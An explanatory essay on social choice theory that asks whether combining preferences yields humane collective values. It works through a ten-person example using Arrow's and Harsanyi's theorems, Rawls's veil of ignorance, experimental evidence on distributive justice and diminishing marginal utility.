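# Does combining people's preferences produce humane collective values?

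## What "humane" means and how preferences are combined

Many theories in ethics, economics and politics derive a society's values from its members' preferences. Elections count votes, utilitarians add up people's wellbeing or the strength of their wants, and economists look for changes that everybody would accept. Social choice theory is the formal study of such procedures. It began with the Marquis de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda in eighteenth-century France, and the economist Kenneth Arrow gave it its modern form in 1951. Much of the theory concerns whether a procedure gives consistent results. Consistent results may not be humane, because a society could act consistently on its members' combined preferences and still treat some of those members with cruelty or neglect.

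### Ten people, two options

In a hypothetical case, ten people must choose between two ways of living together, Equal and Sacrifice. How well each life goes is rated on a scale, with misery near 0 and a splendid life near 100. Under Equal, all ten live at 70. Under Sacrifice, nine live at 80 and one at 1.

If each person votes for the option that gives them the better life, Sacrifice wins by nine votes to one. Sacrifice also wins if we add up the levels, by 721 to 700. Many people would find this outcome ugly. The fault may lie only in these two methods, though many might suspect that it lies in combining preferences at all.

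An aggregation rule is a function that takes information about each person and returns one collective decision or ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines such rules purely by their inputs and outputs, so a great many functions qualify. Ten voters choosing between two options without abstaining can produce 1,024 patterns of votes. If ties are a possible result, there are 3 to the power of 1,024 rules, a number with 489 digits, and dictatorship is one of them. But Kenneth May proved in 1952 that only majority rule accepts every pattern of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and responds in the right direction when someone changes their vote. Anyone who wants all of these properties, and has only votes to go on, must let the nine outvote the one. Giving everyone a veto would protect the tenth person, but it would also favour whatever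 arrangement already exists. If the ten already live under Sacrifice, any one of the nine could block a change.

Votes don't record how much each person stands to gain or lose, so the tally would be the same if the nine gained only one point each. In *The Possibility of Social Choice*, the economist Sen (1999) criticizes voting as a guide to social welfare on these grounds. People can rank the options, but ballots give no direct way to compare one person's wellbeing with another's. Weighting each vote by the voter's stake, meaning what they stand to gain or lose, partly fixes this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Brighouse and Fleurbaey with the result that this weighting always selects the option with the larger total wellbeing. Here the nine have stakes of 10 each, for a total of 90 against the tenth person's 69, so Sacrifice still wins. If Sacrifice had offered the nine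 only 77 each, their stakes would have totaled 63, and the tenth person would have won.

So the sum still selects Sacrifice, even though it uses information that votes leave out. Given the same levels, other rules select a different option. Maximin, a rule modelled on John Rawls's theory of justice, compares only the worst-off person under each option. A prioritarian rule gives a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is, for instance by adding the square roots of people's levels.

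| Rule | Equal | Sacrifice | Selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 | 9 | Sacrifice |
| Votes weighted by stake | 69 | 90 | Sacrifice |
| Sum of levels | 700 | 721 | Sacrifice |
| Sum of square roots | 83.7 | 81.5 | Equal |
| Lowest level (maximin) | 70 | 1 | Equal |

Combining preferences therefore does not in itself force the ugly result. But this only partly answers the question, because there are so many rules that one can always find one that gives the right output in a particular case. Someone who picks square roots because they like the results has learned little about preferences.

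### Preferences, welfare and utility

The example assumed that each person votes for whatever makes their own life go best, but people often don't. A preference is a person's ranking of possible outcomes, which may concern other people's lives as well as their own. Welfare is how well a person's life goes for that person. A mother who skips meals so that her son can eat prefers an outcome that is worse for her. If five of the nine would rather give up their ten points than live alongside someone at level 1, Equal wins six to four, though everyone's welfare level under each option is the same as before.

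Preferences can also diverge from welfare when people adapt to hardship. Sen describes people in long deprivation (a destitute person without hope, an exploited labourer, a subjugated housewife) who come to terms with it, take what pleasure they can from small things and limit their desires to what is feasible. Those desires may be fairly well satisfied even though the people are still deprived. Similarly, after enough years under Sacrifice, the tenth person might stop objecting, and all ten would then vote for it.

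Economists represent preferences with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes. If someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, the numbers could be 3, 2 and 1, or 100, 2 and 1. Preferences between gambles narrow the choice of numbers. If the same person is indifferent between coffee for certain and a coin toss between tea and water, coffee's number must be halfway between the other two, which rules out 100, 2 and 1. The zero point and the size of the unit are still arbitrary, so 30, 20 and 10 would work as well as 3, 2 and 1.

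These numbers look like measurements of welfare, and economists have often treated them as such. *Lessons from economics*, by the philosopher Broome, attributes this to the word "utility". According to Broome's *Utility* (1991), Jeremy Bentham used the word for an object's tendency to produce benefit or happiness. Later economists used it both for a person's good and for the numbers that represent preferences, and confused the two. Arrow recognised the difference in 1951, noting that one could square every number on the scale and describe the same behaviour by saying that the person maximises the expected square root of the new numbers. If a society used such numbers to distribute income, people's tastes for gambling would govern the distribution.

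Attitudes to risk often take the form of a concave utility function, in which each further unit adds less utility than the one before. For example, if a person's utility is the square root of their money, $100 gives 10 and $200 gives about 14.1, so the second $100 adds only about 4.1. This person prefers $100 for certain to a coin toss between $200 and nothing, because the toss has an expected utility of about 7.1. Broome points out that utility may be concave in welfare too, since a certain hour of something that makes life good may be better for someone than an even chance of two hours or none. If the ten people's utilities were the square roots of their welfare, adding utilities would favour Equal, whereas adding welfare favoured Sacrifice. "Maximise total utility" can therefore recommend different options depending on which quantity "utility" refers to.

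Adding also requires interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one person's gain is larger or smaller than another person's loss. Because the unit of a preference-based utility is arbitrary, the tenth person can double every number on their own scale, which changes the totals to 770 for Equal and 722 for Sacrifice. Lionel Robbins and others persuaded many economists in the 1930s that comparisons between minds had no scientific basis. Sen replies that rough comparisons can still be useful. For example, people readily accept that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost, without needing an exact exchange rate between Nero and each Roman.

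The Pareto principle avoids comparisons between people. Under this principle, if everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking should too. If all ten people would rather have a well than a statue, the well ranks higher. The principle does not rank Equal against Sacrifice, because the tenth person disagrees with the nine, and it does not favour undoing Sacrifice once the nine are enjoying it. Even unanimous preferences can rest on mistaken beliefs. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two men both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning.

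Rankings alone do not go far beyond this. Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking and also meet three conditions. The rule must satisfy the Pareto principle, rank each pair of options only by how people rank that pair, and not let one person's preferences always decide the result. Sen reports that adding comparisons of who is worse off than whom is enough to escape the impossibility. An essay from the Institute for New Economic Thinking suggests that, more broadly, the theorem may point to a basic difficulty in judging a society's welfare solely from its members' subjective rankings.

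### Combining moral judgements

Besides people's preferences and welfare, one can combine their judgments about what is right. Suppose the nine better-off people are all selfish, so Sacrifice wins the vote. If someone then asked all ten people whether Sacrifice would be wrong, they might all say yes, including the nine who voted for it. Gravel, Laslier and Trannoy (2000), in *Consistency between tastes and values*, build on a similar distinction. They reserve "tastes" for a person's self-interested point of view and propose a consistency test for individuals who take part in collective choice.

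Judgements, unlike preferences, can be mistaken about something outside the vote. For questions with a right answer, Condorcet's jury theorem gives a reason to trust majorities. If people judge independently and each is right more than half the time, the majority is right more often than any one of them, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. For example, if nine people are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 73% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 27% of the time, and a larger group does worse still. Philosophers dispute whether moral questions have right answers. If they do, a society with a common prejudice gains nothing by pooling its opinions, and the prejudice also breaks the theorem's assumption that people judge independently.

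A group's majority judgement can also contradict the reasons most of its members accept. Kornhauser and Sager described this problem in 1986 for a court with three judges, and it also applies to moral questions. Suppose three people are deciding whether to end a practice. They agree that it should end if, and only if, it causes suffering and the suffering matters. The first person accepts both premises. The second denies only that the practice causes suffering, and the third denies only that the suffering matters. Each premise therefore has majority support, but the majority wants to keep the practice.

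### Two senses of "humane"

In the ordinary sense, a humane outcome treats every affected individual decently, so that nobody lives in misery for the sake of other people's small or cruel satisfactions. Sacrifice fails this standard because the tenth person drops 69 points, almost to the bottom of the scale, so that nine people who would be doing well anyway can have 10 more each. The standard doesn't specify what counts as a small satisfaction, so someone who thought the step from 70 to 80 was momentous might dispute this verdict.

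In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2004) uses "humane" to describe what we, as humans, wish we were, rather than what we are. The essay proposes that a powerful AI act on what humanity's idealised wishes agree on. It illustrates the distinction with Fred, who has decided to kill Steve out of hatred but would be horrified by that decision if the hatred faded. On this view, helping Fred does not include helping him kill Steve.

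The two senses agree for Fred, but they may not for everyone. People could admire ruthlessness and wish they were more ruthless, and acting on that wish would be humane in Yudkowsky's sense but brutal in the ordinary one. The ordinary sense has to be the standard here, because one of the questions is whether people's better selves would choose decency.

The standard for judging whether an outcome is humane must also be independent of the combined preferences. If a humane outcome is defined as whichever one the combined preferences favour, those preferences are humane by definition, even if the ten people choose Sacrifice or something worse. Yudkowsky makes the related point that calling a process a "volition-extrapolating dynamic" does not make it one, since someone could give that name to a procedure that pictures Fred as a potted plant and decodes the waving leaves. Every standard of decency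 may ultimately come from somebody's preferences, but independence requires only that a person can think the vote was cruel without thinking it was miscounted. The tenth person can do this, and so can any of the nine.

A theorist could also get an empty yes in the opposite way, by imposing a ranking with Equal above Sacrifice, whatever the ten people want. A rule can count as an aggregation rule even if it ignores its inputs, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such "imposed" rules satisfy all of Arrow's conditions except the Pareto principle. The result would be humane, but people's preferences would have played no part in it. Serious proposals are subtler. They leave out certain preferences, add weights, or ask what people would want under better conditions, which makes it hard to tell how much of the decency comes from the people and how much from the theorist.

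### Grounds for hope and for doubt

Combined preferences might turn out humane without that kind of help for three main reasons. First, diminishing returns make sharing attractive, since a resource usually does more for someone who has little than for someone who has plenty. Second, people tend to reject their worst desires on reflection, as Fred would. Third, coordination can bring about decent outcomes that people already want but cannot reach alone, such as ending a custom that each family keeps up only because the others do.

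There are four objections to the idea that combining preferences produces humane values. First, people are separate, so gains to nine people do not compensate a tenth who receives none of them. Second, a rule that counts everyone's preferences also counts those of people who enjoy another person's suffering. Third, some of those affected are not counted, because they do not vote (a limit of elections that Sen stresses), are animals, or are not yet born. Fourth, when a procedure does give humane results, they may come from its designer's choices rather than from combining preferences.

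## Harsanyi's case for adding preferences up

In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can combine people's rankings and meet a short list of modest conditions. Four years later John Harsanyi proved that if people have preferences about gambles as well as outcomes, only a weighted sum meets a different list of conditions that looks just as modest. He saw this as a justification of utilitarianism. In the ten-person case, the plain sum selected Sacrifice, in which one person lives at level 1 so that nine can live at 80 instead of 70. Readers who find that outcome ugly have reason to examine how strong Harsanyi's argument is.

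### Arrow's theorem

Arrow considered rules that take each person's ranking of the options and return one ranking for the group. With three or more options and at least two people, the rule had to meet these conditions:

- It works for every possible set of individual rankings.
- The group's ranking covers every pair of options and is consistent, so that if x ranks above y and y above z, x ranks above z.
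- It satisfies the Pareto principle.
- The group's ranking of x and y depends only on how people rank x against y (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
- Nobody is a dictator, meaning someone whose preferences always become the group's.

No rule meets all five. A set of people is decisive if, for any options x and y, the group ranks x above y whenever everyone in the set does, whatever the others think. By the Pareto principle, everyone together is decisive. Any decisive set with more than one member can be split into two teams, Red and Blue, with everyone outside it as Green. Suppose Red rank the options x, y, z, Blue rank them y, z, x, and Green rank them z, x, y. Red and Blue both put y above z, so the group does too. If the group also puts x above z, Red have prevailed alone, because Blue and Green both prefer z. If it doesn't, then y is above z and z is at least level with x, so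 y is above x, and Blue have prevailed alone, because Red and Green both prefer x. By independence, a team that prevails alone on a pair once will always prevail on it, and a similar argument extends this to every other pair. So one of the two teams is decisive by itself. Repeating the split shrinks the decisive set to a single person, who is a dictator.

Independence is a major reason that combining preferences can produce inhumane collective values. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, illustrate this with an example from Pearce. Five kindergarten children face two options. Under x, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies a long and terrifying death. Under y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth recovers. Four of the five children prefer x. Independence requires the group's ranking of x and y to stay the same however much the fifth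 child minds dying.

Asking the children about gambles could show how much they care about each outcome, but independence forbids using the answers. A child who would refuse even a tiny risk of death in exchange for one more toy evidently cares far more about living than about the toy. That comparison involves a third option, in which this child dies, and independence requires that the ranking of two options depend only on preferences between those two. With only two options, preferences over gambles add nothing to the ranking, since anyone who prefers x wants the highest possible chance of x. Arrow's impossibility therefore holds even when people have full preferences over gambles. The tenth person under Sacrifice is in much the same position as the fifth child, and a rule that cannot take into account the size of a loss cannot single out either of them for protection.

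### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi let independence go. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, identify this, together with the restriction to a particular kind of preference over gambles, as the way Harsanyi escaped Arrow's result. The theorem of 1955 has three premises:

- Each person's preferences obey expected utility theory. One can give every outcome a number so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average number, weighting each outcome by its probability.
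- Society's preferences obey expected utility theory too.
- The Pareto principle holds. If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is society, and if someone prefers one of them and nobody prefers the other, society prefers it as well.

These premises imply that society's utility W is a weighted sum of individual utilities, W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ, plus a constant that doesn't affect any choice. This is surprising because none of the premises involves addition.

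An example with two people shows how the proof works. Outcome P gives Ann a utility of 10 and Bob 0, Q gives Ann 0 and Bob 10, and R gives each of them 5. A coin toss between P and Q has an expected utility of 5 for each person, so both are indifferent between the toss and R. By the Pareto principle, society must be indifferent too. Society also obeys expected utility theory, so it values the toss at the average of its values for P and Q, and its value for R must therefore lie exactly halfway between them. The same reasoning covers every mixture of every pair of outcomes, so society's utility must be a linear function of individual utilities, which makes it a weighted sum. The weights are positive because society is better off whenever one person gains and nobody loses.

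The example also shows how the theorem conflicts with a concern for equality. If society added the square roots of Ann's and Bob's utilities, it would value P and Q at about 3.2 each and R at about 4.5. It would then prefer R to the coin toss, although neither Ann nor Bob does. Anyone who wants society to prefer R because it is equal has to give up a premise. Peter Diamond gave up the premise that society's preferences follow expected utility theory, and defenders of concave rules give up premises in various ways.

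Harsanyi's result has held up when economists loosened the premises about individuals. Real people are often unsure what they want. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, model such a person as having a set of utility functions and withholding judgement whenever these conflict. They add a second Pareto condition, that if nobody thinks one gamble is at least as good as another, society shouldn't either. It follows that however one utility function is picked from each person's set, society's set must include a weighted sum of those picked. So if everyone has a utility function in common, society must have it too. This is reassuring if people share decent values, but society must also take on any indifference they all share to the suffering of someone outside the group.

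### The missing weights

The theorem leaves the weights open. Suppose Ann and Bob inherit some money together and have to buy either a cabin in the mountains or one on the coast. Ann's utilities are 6 for the mountains and 4 for the coast, and Bob's are 3 and 8. The coast wins by 12 to 9. Multiplying Ann's utilities by ten, to 60 and 40, leaves her preferences over every possible gamble unchanged, but now the mountains win by 63 to 48. This has the same effect as giving Ann ten times the weight, and we couldn't work out which scale is right from any choice that either of them could make.

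If we treat the levels in the ten-person case as utilities and weight everyone equally, Sacrifice wins because total gains are 90 points and total losses are 69. Equal wins if the tenth person's weight is above about 1.3 and everyone else's is 1. Harsanyi's premises allow the tenth person a weight of either 1.4 or 0.01, so the theorem alone doesn't settle whether Sacrifice is better than Equal.

Some economists have doubted that any scale for adding people's utilities could be right, while others have looked for a common one. In *What is the general Welfare?*, Manski (2025) quotes Arrow's 1951 remark that it "seems to make no sense" to add one person's utility to another's, and contrasts it with a 1978 paper in which Arrow adopted the utilitarians' starting point.

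Applied work usually uses money as the common measure. Economists estimate how much each person could pay after a policy change and still be as well off as before, then add up or average the amounts. Suppose a rich household would pay $1,000 to keep a bus route away from its garden, and thirty poor households would pay $20 each to have the bus. The total against the bus is $1,000 and the total for it is $600, so the method rejects the route. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, object that such methods implicitly and implausibly assume an extra dollar does as much for a rich person as for a poor one. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey propose looking at the median amount alongside the average, partly because the median requires no comparison of how strongly different people feel. They also show that ranking policies by the median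 violates Harsanyi's version of the Pareto principle. The median can also miss severe suffering. In the ten-person case, the median person gains ten points from Sacrifice, and would still gain them if the tenth person were being tortured.

Another approach is to rescale everyone's utilities so that each person's worst option is 0 and their best is 1. Peitler and Schlag prove that two versions of this approach follow from weakened forms of Arrow's conditions. One version takes the worst and best from the options currently available. It does badly in the kindergarten case. When only x and y are available, four children have a utility of 1 for x and 0 for y, and the fifth has the reverse, so x wins by 4 to 1. Whenever there are only two options and nobody is indifferent, this rule is the same as majority voting.

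In the other version, the scale covers everything that could conceivably happen, including outcomes in which one of the other four children dies. For those four, losing one toy now moves them from 1 to perhaps 0.999, so y scores nearly 5, x scores 4, and the fifth child lives. This is a clear improvement, but it doesn't help the tenth person, because Sacrifice still wins by 7.21 to 7.00 if everyone's conceivable lives run from level 0 to level 100.

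The wider scale also has its own problem, because someone has to decide which outcomes count as conceivable. If Bob longs for eternal life ten times as much as for anything else, adding eternal life to the list makes all his everyday stakes count a tenth as much as before. Peitler and Schlag criticise a related proposal because, without further restrictions, a planner could justify nearly any decision by handpicking the outcomes that set the scale. Their own version takes the list of possible alternatives as given, so whoever draws up that list faces the same temptation.

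### Imagining other people's lives

Harsanyi's own solution was to ask people for richer preferences. In an example from Greaves and Lederman, Makena prefers meat to fish and Laurence prefers fish to meat, but these rankings alone don't let us compare one person's well-being with the other's. Makena may also have a preference between being Makena, with Makena's tastes, eating meat, and being Laurence, with Laurence's tastes, eating fish. Philosophers call this an extended preference. A ranking of such lives compares different people's levels of well-being, and extended preferences over gambles would also provide a common unit for measuring their gains and losses.

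This gives a single set of comparisons only if everyone's extended preferences agree. Harsanyi thought they ultimately would. People's tastes have causes, and he argued that if the description of a life includes whatever caused the person's tastes, two people have nothing left to disagree about.

Greaves and Lederman defend the idea of extended preferences but reject this argument, using an example from Broome. Olga values understanding more than money, and Neil the reverse. Olga would rather be an academic whose upbringing led them to love academic work than a banker whose upbringing led them to love banking. Neil would rather be the banker. Including the causes in the description doesn't make them agree, because each still judges both lives by the values they actually have.

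Disagreement of this kind can make it impossible to respect everyone's preferences about their own life. Suppose Olga and Neil each prefer situation W to situation Z for themselves. Suppose also that everyone, including them, would rather be Olga in Z than Neil in W, and would rather be Neil in Z than Olga in W. If we respect all these preferences, we get a circular ranking in which Olga in W is better off than Olga in Z, who is better off than Neil in W, who is better off than Neil in Z, who is better off than Olga in W.

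One could avoid the circle by requiring a rational person's preferences to fit the facts about who is better off. If rational people can still disagree where there is no such fact, then one life is better than another only when nobody rationally prefers the reverse. A single person who thinks education makes life worse would stop us from saying that it makes life better, and in a country of millions hardly any two people's lives would be comparable. A stricter requirement, that rational people all have exactly the preferences that match the facts, would bring agreement, but those facts were supposed to come from people's preferences. Greaves and Lederman suggest dropping extended preferences and either comparing the positions that outcomes occupy in each person's ranking or treating strength of desire as a basic fact that can be compared across people. They say that the second idea in particular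 has had little attention.

Few people would conclude from this that wellbeing can't be compared between people. Greaves and Lederman themselves treat it as obvious that giving up $5 reduces a donor's wellbeing by less than a mosquito net increases that of a child in a malarial region. But if nobody can derive such comparisons from preferences alone, whoever sets the weights in Harsanyi's sum must make a judgement that the theorem doesn't supply, and a callous planner could cite the theorem just as a kind one could.

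### Do these utilities measure welfare?

Sen, in the 1970s, and later the economist John Weymark objected that even with the weights settled, Harsanyi's sum wouldn't be utilitarian in the traditional sense. Utilitarians add up welfare, whereas Harsanyi adds up numbers that represent preferences over gambles, and his theorem doesn't show that these numbers measure how well anyone's life goes. If everyone is cautious and their utility is the square root of their welfare, Harsanyi's total is higher for Equal, as before. If everyone is adventurous and their utility is the square of their welfare, the total gives more weight to gains for people who are already doing well. In the ten-person case, the totals would be 49,000 for Equal and 57,601 for Sacrifice, a proportionally much wider gap than 700 to 721.

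Broome has defended Harsanyi on this point, as has Hilary Greaves in a 2016 paper. Greaves replies that the objection assumes a scale on which welfare already has exact amounts. Everyone can agree that a cure would do Ann more good than a holiday, but it's unclear what it would mean for the cure to do her exactly three times as much. One sensible meaning is that a one-in-three chance of the cure is as good for her as the holiday for certain. If we adopt that meaning, the scale we get from gambles is the scale of welfare. Harsanyi had written in 1953 of "a close affinity" between the utility of welfare economics and the utility of choices involving risk.

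The reply seems right that ordinary talk of welfare doesn't specify a scale for measuring it. For the tenth person, though, it hardly matters which side is right. On either view, whether Equal has the highest total depends on how people feel about gambles, and a group that likes risk would protect its worst-off member less than a cautious group would.

### When people disagree about probabilities

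Harsanyi's gambles have known probabilities, like the toss of a fair coin. In most real decisions people disagree about the odds, and then the theorem no longer holds.

Suppose Ann thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is 60% and Bob thinks it is 40%. Bob can take a private gamble that wins him 10 if it stays dry and loses him 11 if it rains. By his estimate, it is worth 1.6 on average. Ann is indifferent to Bob's gamble, so by the Pareto principle society should favour it. But society values it above zero only if it puts the chance of rain below about 48%. Ann has a similar gamble that wins her 10 if it rains and loses her 11 if it stays dry, which society values above zero only if it puts the chance of rain above about 52%. No probability meets both conditions. Society can avoid this conflict only by giving one of them a weight of zero, which makes it indifferent to whatever happens to that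 person and so violates the full Pareto principle.

Hylland and Zeckhauser published a result in 1979, and Philippe Mongin published others in the 1990s, showing that respecting unanimous preferences leads to dictatorship once beliefs differ. Danan and colleagues showed in 2016 that the problem partly disappears when people are less sure of their beliefs. If Ann considers any probability from 50% to 70% possible and Bob any from 40% to 60%, their ranges overlap, and a society whose beliefs lie within the overlap can give weight to both.

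*When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (Nakamura 2026) shows that this escape is fragile. In its model, each person has a function cᵢ that rates how plausible they find every probability p, with zero for the most plausible and higher numbers for less plausible ones. The Pareto principle then requires society's own function c₀ to satisfy c₀(p) ≥ aᵢcᵢ(p) for every person i and every p, where aᵢ is that person's weight. Society must find some probability most plausible, so c₀ is zero for at least one p. For that p, cᵢ must also be zero for everyone with a positive weight. So unless there is a probability that everyone finds most plausible, society has to ignore somebody by giving them zero weight.

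The problem remains even when people's beliefs are close. If nine people find a 30% chance of rain most plausible and a tenth finds 31% most plausible, society must give zero weight either to the tenth person or to all nine others. Nakamura does assume that each person cares about some pair of outcomes that nobody else cares about, which makes private gambles like Ann's and Bob's possible.

The best response is probably to weaken the Pareto principle. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler proposed in 2004 that it should apply only to gambles whose probabilities everyone agrees on. This restores the weighted sum. Another advantage is that society would no longer have to favour a duel that two overconfident men both want. But society would sometimes overrule a choice that all its members want, and Harsanyi's premises would lose some of the simplicity that made them attractive.

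### Choosing without knowing who you will be

Harsanyi also gave an argument for equal weights, first published in 1953. In it, you choose between societies knowing that you have an equal chance of being any member of the one you pick, with that person's tastes and circumstances. If a society has n people, you have a 1/n chance of getting each person's utility, so your expected utility is the average. A rational chooser therefore picks the society with the highest average utility, which also has the highest total if the societies have the same number of people.

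In the ten-person case, again taking the levels as utilities, Sacrifice offers an average of 72.1 and Equal offers 70, so the chooser accepts a one-in-ten chance of a wretched life for a nine-in-ten chance of ten extra points. The argument is appealing because it makes even a selfish chooser impartial, since someone who might be the tenth person has a reason to care about that person. But it relies on comparing Olga's life with Neil's, so it faces the same difficulties as extended preferences, and two choosers with different values might choose differently.

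The philosopher John Rawls used a similar thought experiment in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) but reached a different conclusion. People in Rawls's original position choose the basic principles of their society behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own talents, wealth or place in it. As *Rights redistribution and COVID-19 lockdown policy* points out, they also don't know how likely they are to end up in any particular place, so they can't calculate an average. Rawls argued that they would first secure equal basic liberties for everyone, then allow social and economic inequalities only if these benefit the worst-off as much as possible and are attached to positions open to all. The requirement to benefit the worst-off is the difference principle, the model for maximin, which selected Equal. Rawls separately objected that utilitarianism overlooks the distinction between persons.

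*Cultural theory and political philosophy* presents the Rawlsian choice as a product of pessimism and a dislike of risk and unknown odds. Rawls also argued that the choice binds people for life, that some outcomes would be intolerable, and that nobody should agree to principles they couldn't bear to live under if they came out badly. Still, maximin, which looks only at the worst position, can seem extreme. Suppose one society has everyone at 50, and another has nine people at 90 and one at 49. Maximin picks the first. Harsanyi complained in 1975 that someone who lived by this rule could never cross a street. Rawls meant the rule for the basic structure of a society rather than for daily life, but that doesn't answer the example of the two societies, which is about basic structure.

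The philosopher R. M. Hare argued that Rawls's reasons support a milder rule. People insure their houses because losing a house with no money to replace it would be a calamity, but they don't spend everything they have on making the worst case as good as possible. By the same reasoning, people behind the veil would guarantee everyone an acceptable minimum and then let the better-off gain a lot even if the worst-off lost a little.

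### What groups chose in experiments

The political scientists Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) thought philosophers could not settle this by introspection, so they put the question to groups of students. In *Choosing Justice*, they report 98 experiments at universities in Manitoba, Maryland, Florida and Warsaw. In the basic version, five students read about four principles for distributing income: the highest floor (the lowest income anyone receives), the highest average, the highest average with a guaranteed floor, and the highest average with a limit on the range between the top and bottom incomes. If they chose a guaranteed floor or a range limit, they had to specify the amount.

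A sample problem in the booklet gave the students four distributions of yearly household income, each with five income classes. The averages below assume the classes are equally large.

| Distribution | Top income | Lowest income | Average | Range | A principle that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $32,000 | $12,000 | $21,600 | $20,000 | Highest average |
| 2 | $28,000 | $13,000 | $20,000 | $15,000 | Highest average, range of at most $15,000 |
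| 3 | $31,000 | $14,000 | $21,200 | $17,000 | Highest average, floor of $14,000 |
| 4 | $21,000 | $15,000 | $18,200 | $6,000 | Highest floor |

The students had to pass a test on the principles. They then made four practice choices for real money, drawing a slip from a bag to learn their income class and receiving $1 for every $10,000 of income. Next, the group discussed which principle to adopt, for about 25 minutes on average, and could add its own. Adopting a principle required a unanimous vote by secret ballot. The experimenters then picked a distribution that fitted the group's principle and assigned each student to an income class at random. If the group failed to agree, the experimenters picked a distribution at random.

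The only groups that failed to agree were seven in Poland, where the experimenters ended the session at the first deadlock. Of the 81 groups that made a choice, about 78% chose the highest average with a guaranteed floor. Ten chose the highest average with no guarantee, the principle Frohlich and Oppenheimer associate with Harsanyi. One chose the highest floor, Rawls's principle. Under the basic conditions, all 14 North American groups chose a guaranteed floor, as did nine of the twelve Polish groups that reached a decision.

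The students in the recorded discussions sound a lot like Hare. They worried about people starving, but also about removing the incentive to work. In one exchange, a student thought a civilised society should be able to carry 10% of its people, and another suggested 2%, to cover widows, orphans and those who could not look after themselves.

These results call for caution because the subjects were students, the stakes were tens of dollars rather than lifetime incomes, and everyone still knew who they were outside the laboratory, including one who planned to be earning a great deal after the age of fifty. Frohlich and Oppenheimer tried to test some of these worries by raising the apparent stakes, by telling some students that they would lose money from a $40 credit, and by removing every mention of justice from one version. The groups also agreed more on having a floor than on how high it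 should be, which the 78% figure doesn't show. The average floor was between about $10,300 and $11,300 at the three North American sites, just above a hypothetical poverty line of $10,000, and about $19,700 in Poland.

Later experiments have also found little support for the difference principle. Only 9% of subjects in a 2005 study by Traub and colleagues, and 13.7% in a 2010 study by Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch, behaved as it requires. Schildberg-Hörisch did find that people chose more equal divisions behind a veil than when they knew their position. In *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026), Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues repeated Frohlich and Oppenheimer's design with groups of AI agents, which favoured the guaranteed floor even more uniformly than the students had. Rawls still preferred the difference principle in an introduction to the paperback edition of *Political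 Liberalism*, but he had come to count a guaranteed sufficient minimum among the reasonable alternatives.

Paulo and Pölzler (2020), in *X-Phi and Impartiality Thought Experiments*, argue that if most subjects favour a judgement behind a veil, this supports the judgement, provided the veil is effective and robust. The experiments meet this condition only roughly, but they make it hard to maintain that impartial people would obviously choose the highest average, since so few groups did. In the ten-person case, any guaranteed level between 2 and 70 would rule out Sacrifice and leave Equal.

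### A weight for everyone, a minimum for nobody

Harsanyi's theorem provides no such guarantee. It does ensure that everyone counts. Because each weight is positive, the tenth person's preference decides the matter whenever the others are indifferent, and the collective ranking can't favor making that person worse off unless someone else gains. But the gain per person can be very small if enough people benefit. With equal weights, the nine need to gain only about 7.7 points each to outweigh the tenth person's loss of 69. If a million people gained, 0.00007 points each would be enough.

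A group that wants a minimum can add one as a separate rule, as most of the student groups did, but by Harsanyi's theorem it then has to give up one of the premises. Without such a rule, adding up utilities protects the worst-off only if utility falls so steeply near the bottom that other people's gains rarely make up for one person's misery. In the ten-person case, if levels 70 and 80 keep utilities of 70 and 80, level 1 would need a utility below −20 for Equal to have the higher total.

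## Diminishing returns: when a sum of preferences shares things out

Economists have long thought that money and goods have diminishing marginal utility, meaning that each extra unit adds less utility the more a person already has. A loaf of bread matters much more to someone with nothing to eat than to someone with a full larder. When people's utility functions are concave in this way, a plain sum of their utilities favours sharing, even if nobody involved cares about equality.

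### Handing goods out one unit at a time

In *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879), the economist Edgeworth asked how to distribute a fixed stock of goods to produce the most pleasure. He imagined handing it out in small increments. If everyone gets the same pleasure from the same amount, the first increment can go to anybody. The second should go to somebody else, because a person who has nothing yet would get more pleasure from it than the first person would. When the stock runs out, everyone has the same amount.

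Suppose Ann and Bob share 100 units, Ann gets x, and both have the utility function u. Their total utility is u(x) + u(100 − x). Giving Ann slightly more raises the total if her marginal utility is higher than Bob's and lowers it if hers is lower, so the total is highest when their marginal utilities are equal. Since marginal utility falls as holdings rise, that happens only at 50 each. With square-root utilities, the total is 14.1 for an equal split, 13.4 for an 80–20 split, and 10 if one person takes everything.

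Pigou applied this reasoning to incomes in *The Economics of Welfare*. Moving income from a rich person to a poor person "of similar temperament" satisfies more intense wants at the expense of less intense ones, so it raises total satisfaction as long as it doesn't shrink the national income. Pigou thought the rich would lose even less satisfaction than this suggests, because much of what they enjoy is being richer than others, and they keep that if all rich people lose income together. Britain was very unequal before the First World War. The 12,000 richest families received about a fifteenth of the national income, while a survey of working-class households in four industrial towns found 27% of the children in families too poor for a healthy existence.

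Diminishing returns also change the ten-person case. Suppose a person's level is ten times the square root of the goods they have. Equal, with everyone at 70, then requires 490 units of goods, 49 each. If someone took nearly everything from the tenth person, leaving a level of 1, and shared it among the other nine, those nine would rise only to about 74, and the total would fall from 700 to 665. Getting all nine to 80 would take 576 units, so dividing the same goods differently could not bring about Sacrifice. The tenth person's misery would have to produce more goods, as forced labour might. Diminishing returns therefore give people some protection against having their goods taken, but much less against exploitation that adds to the supply of goods.

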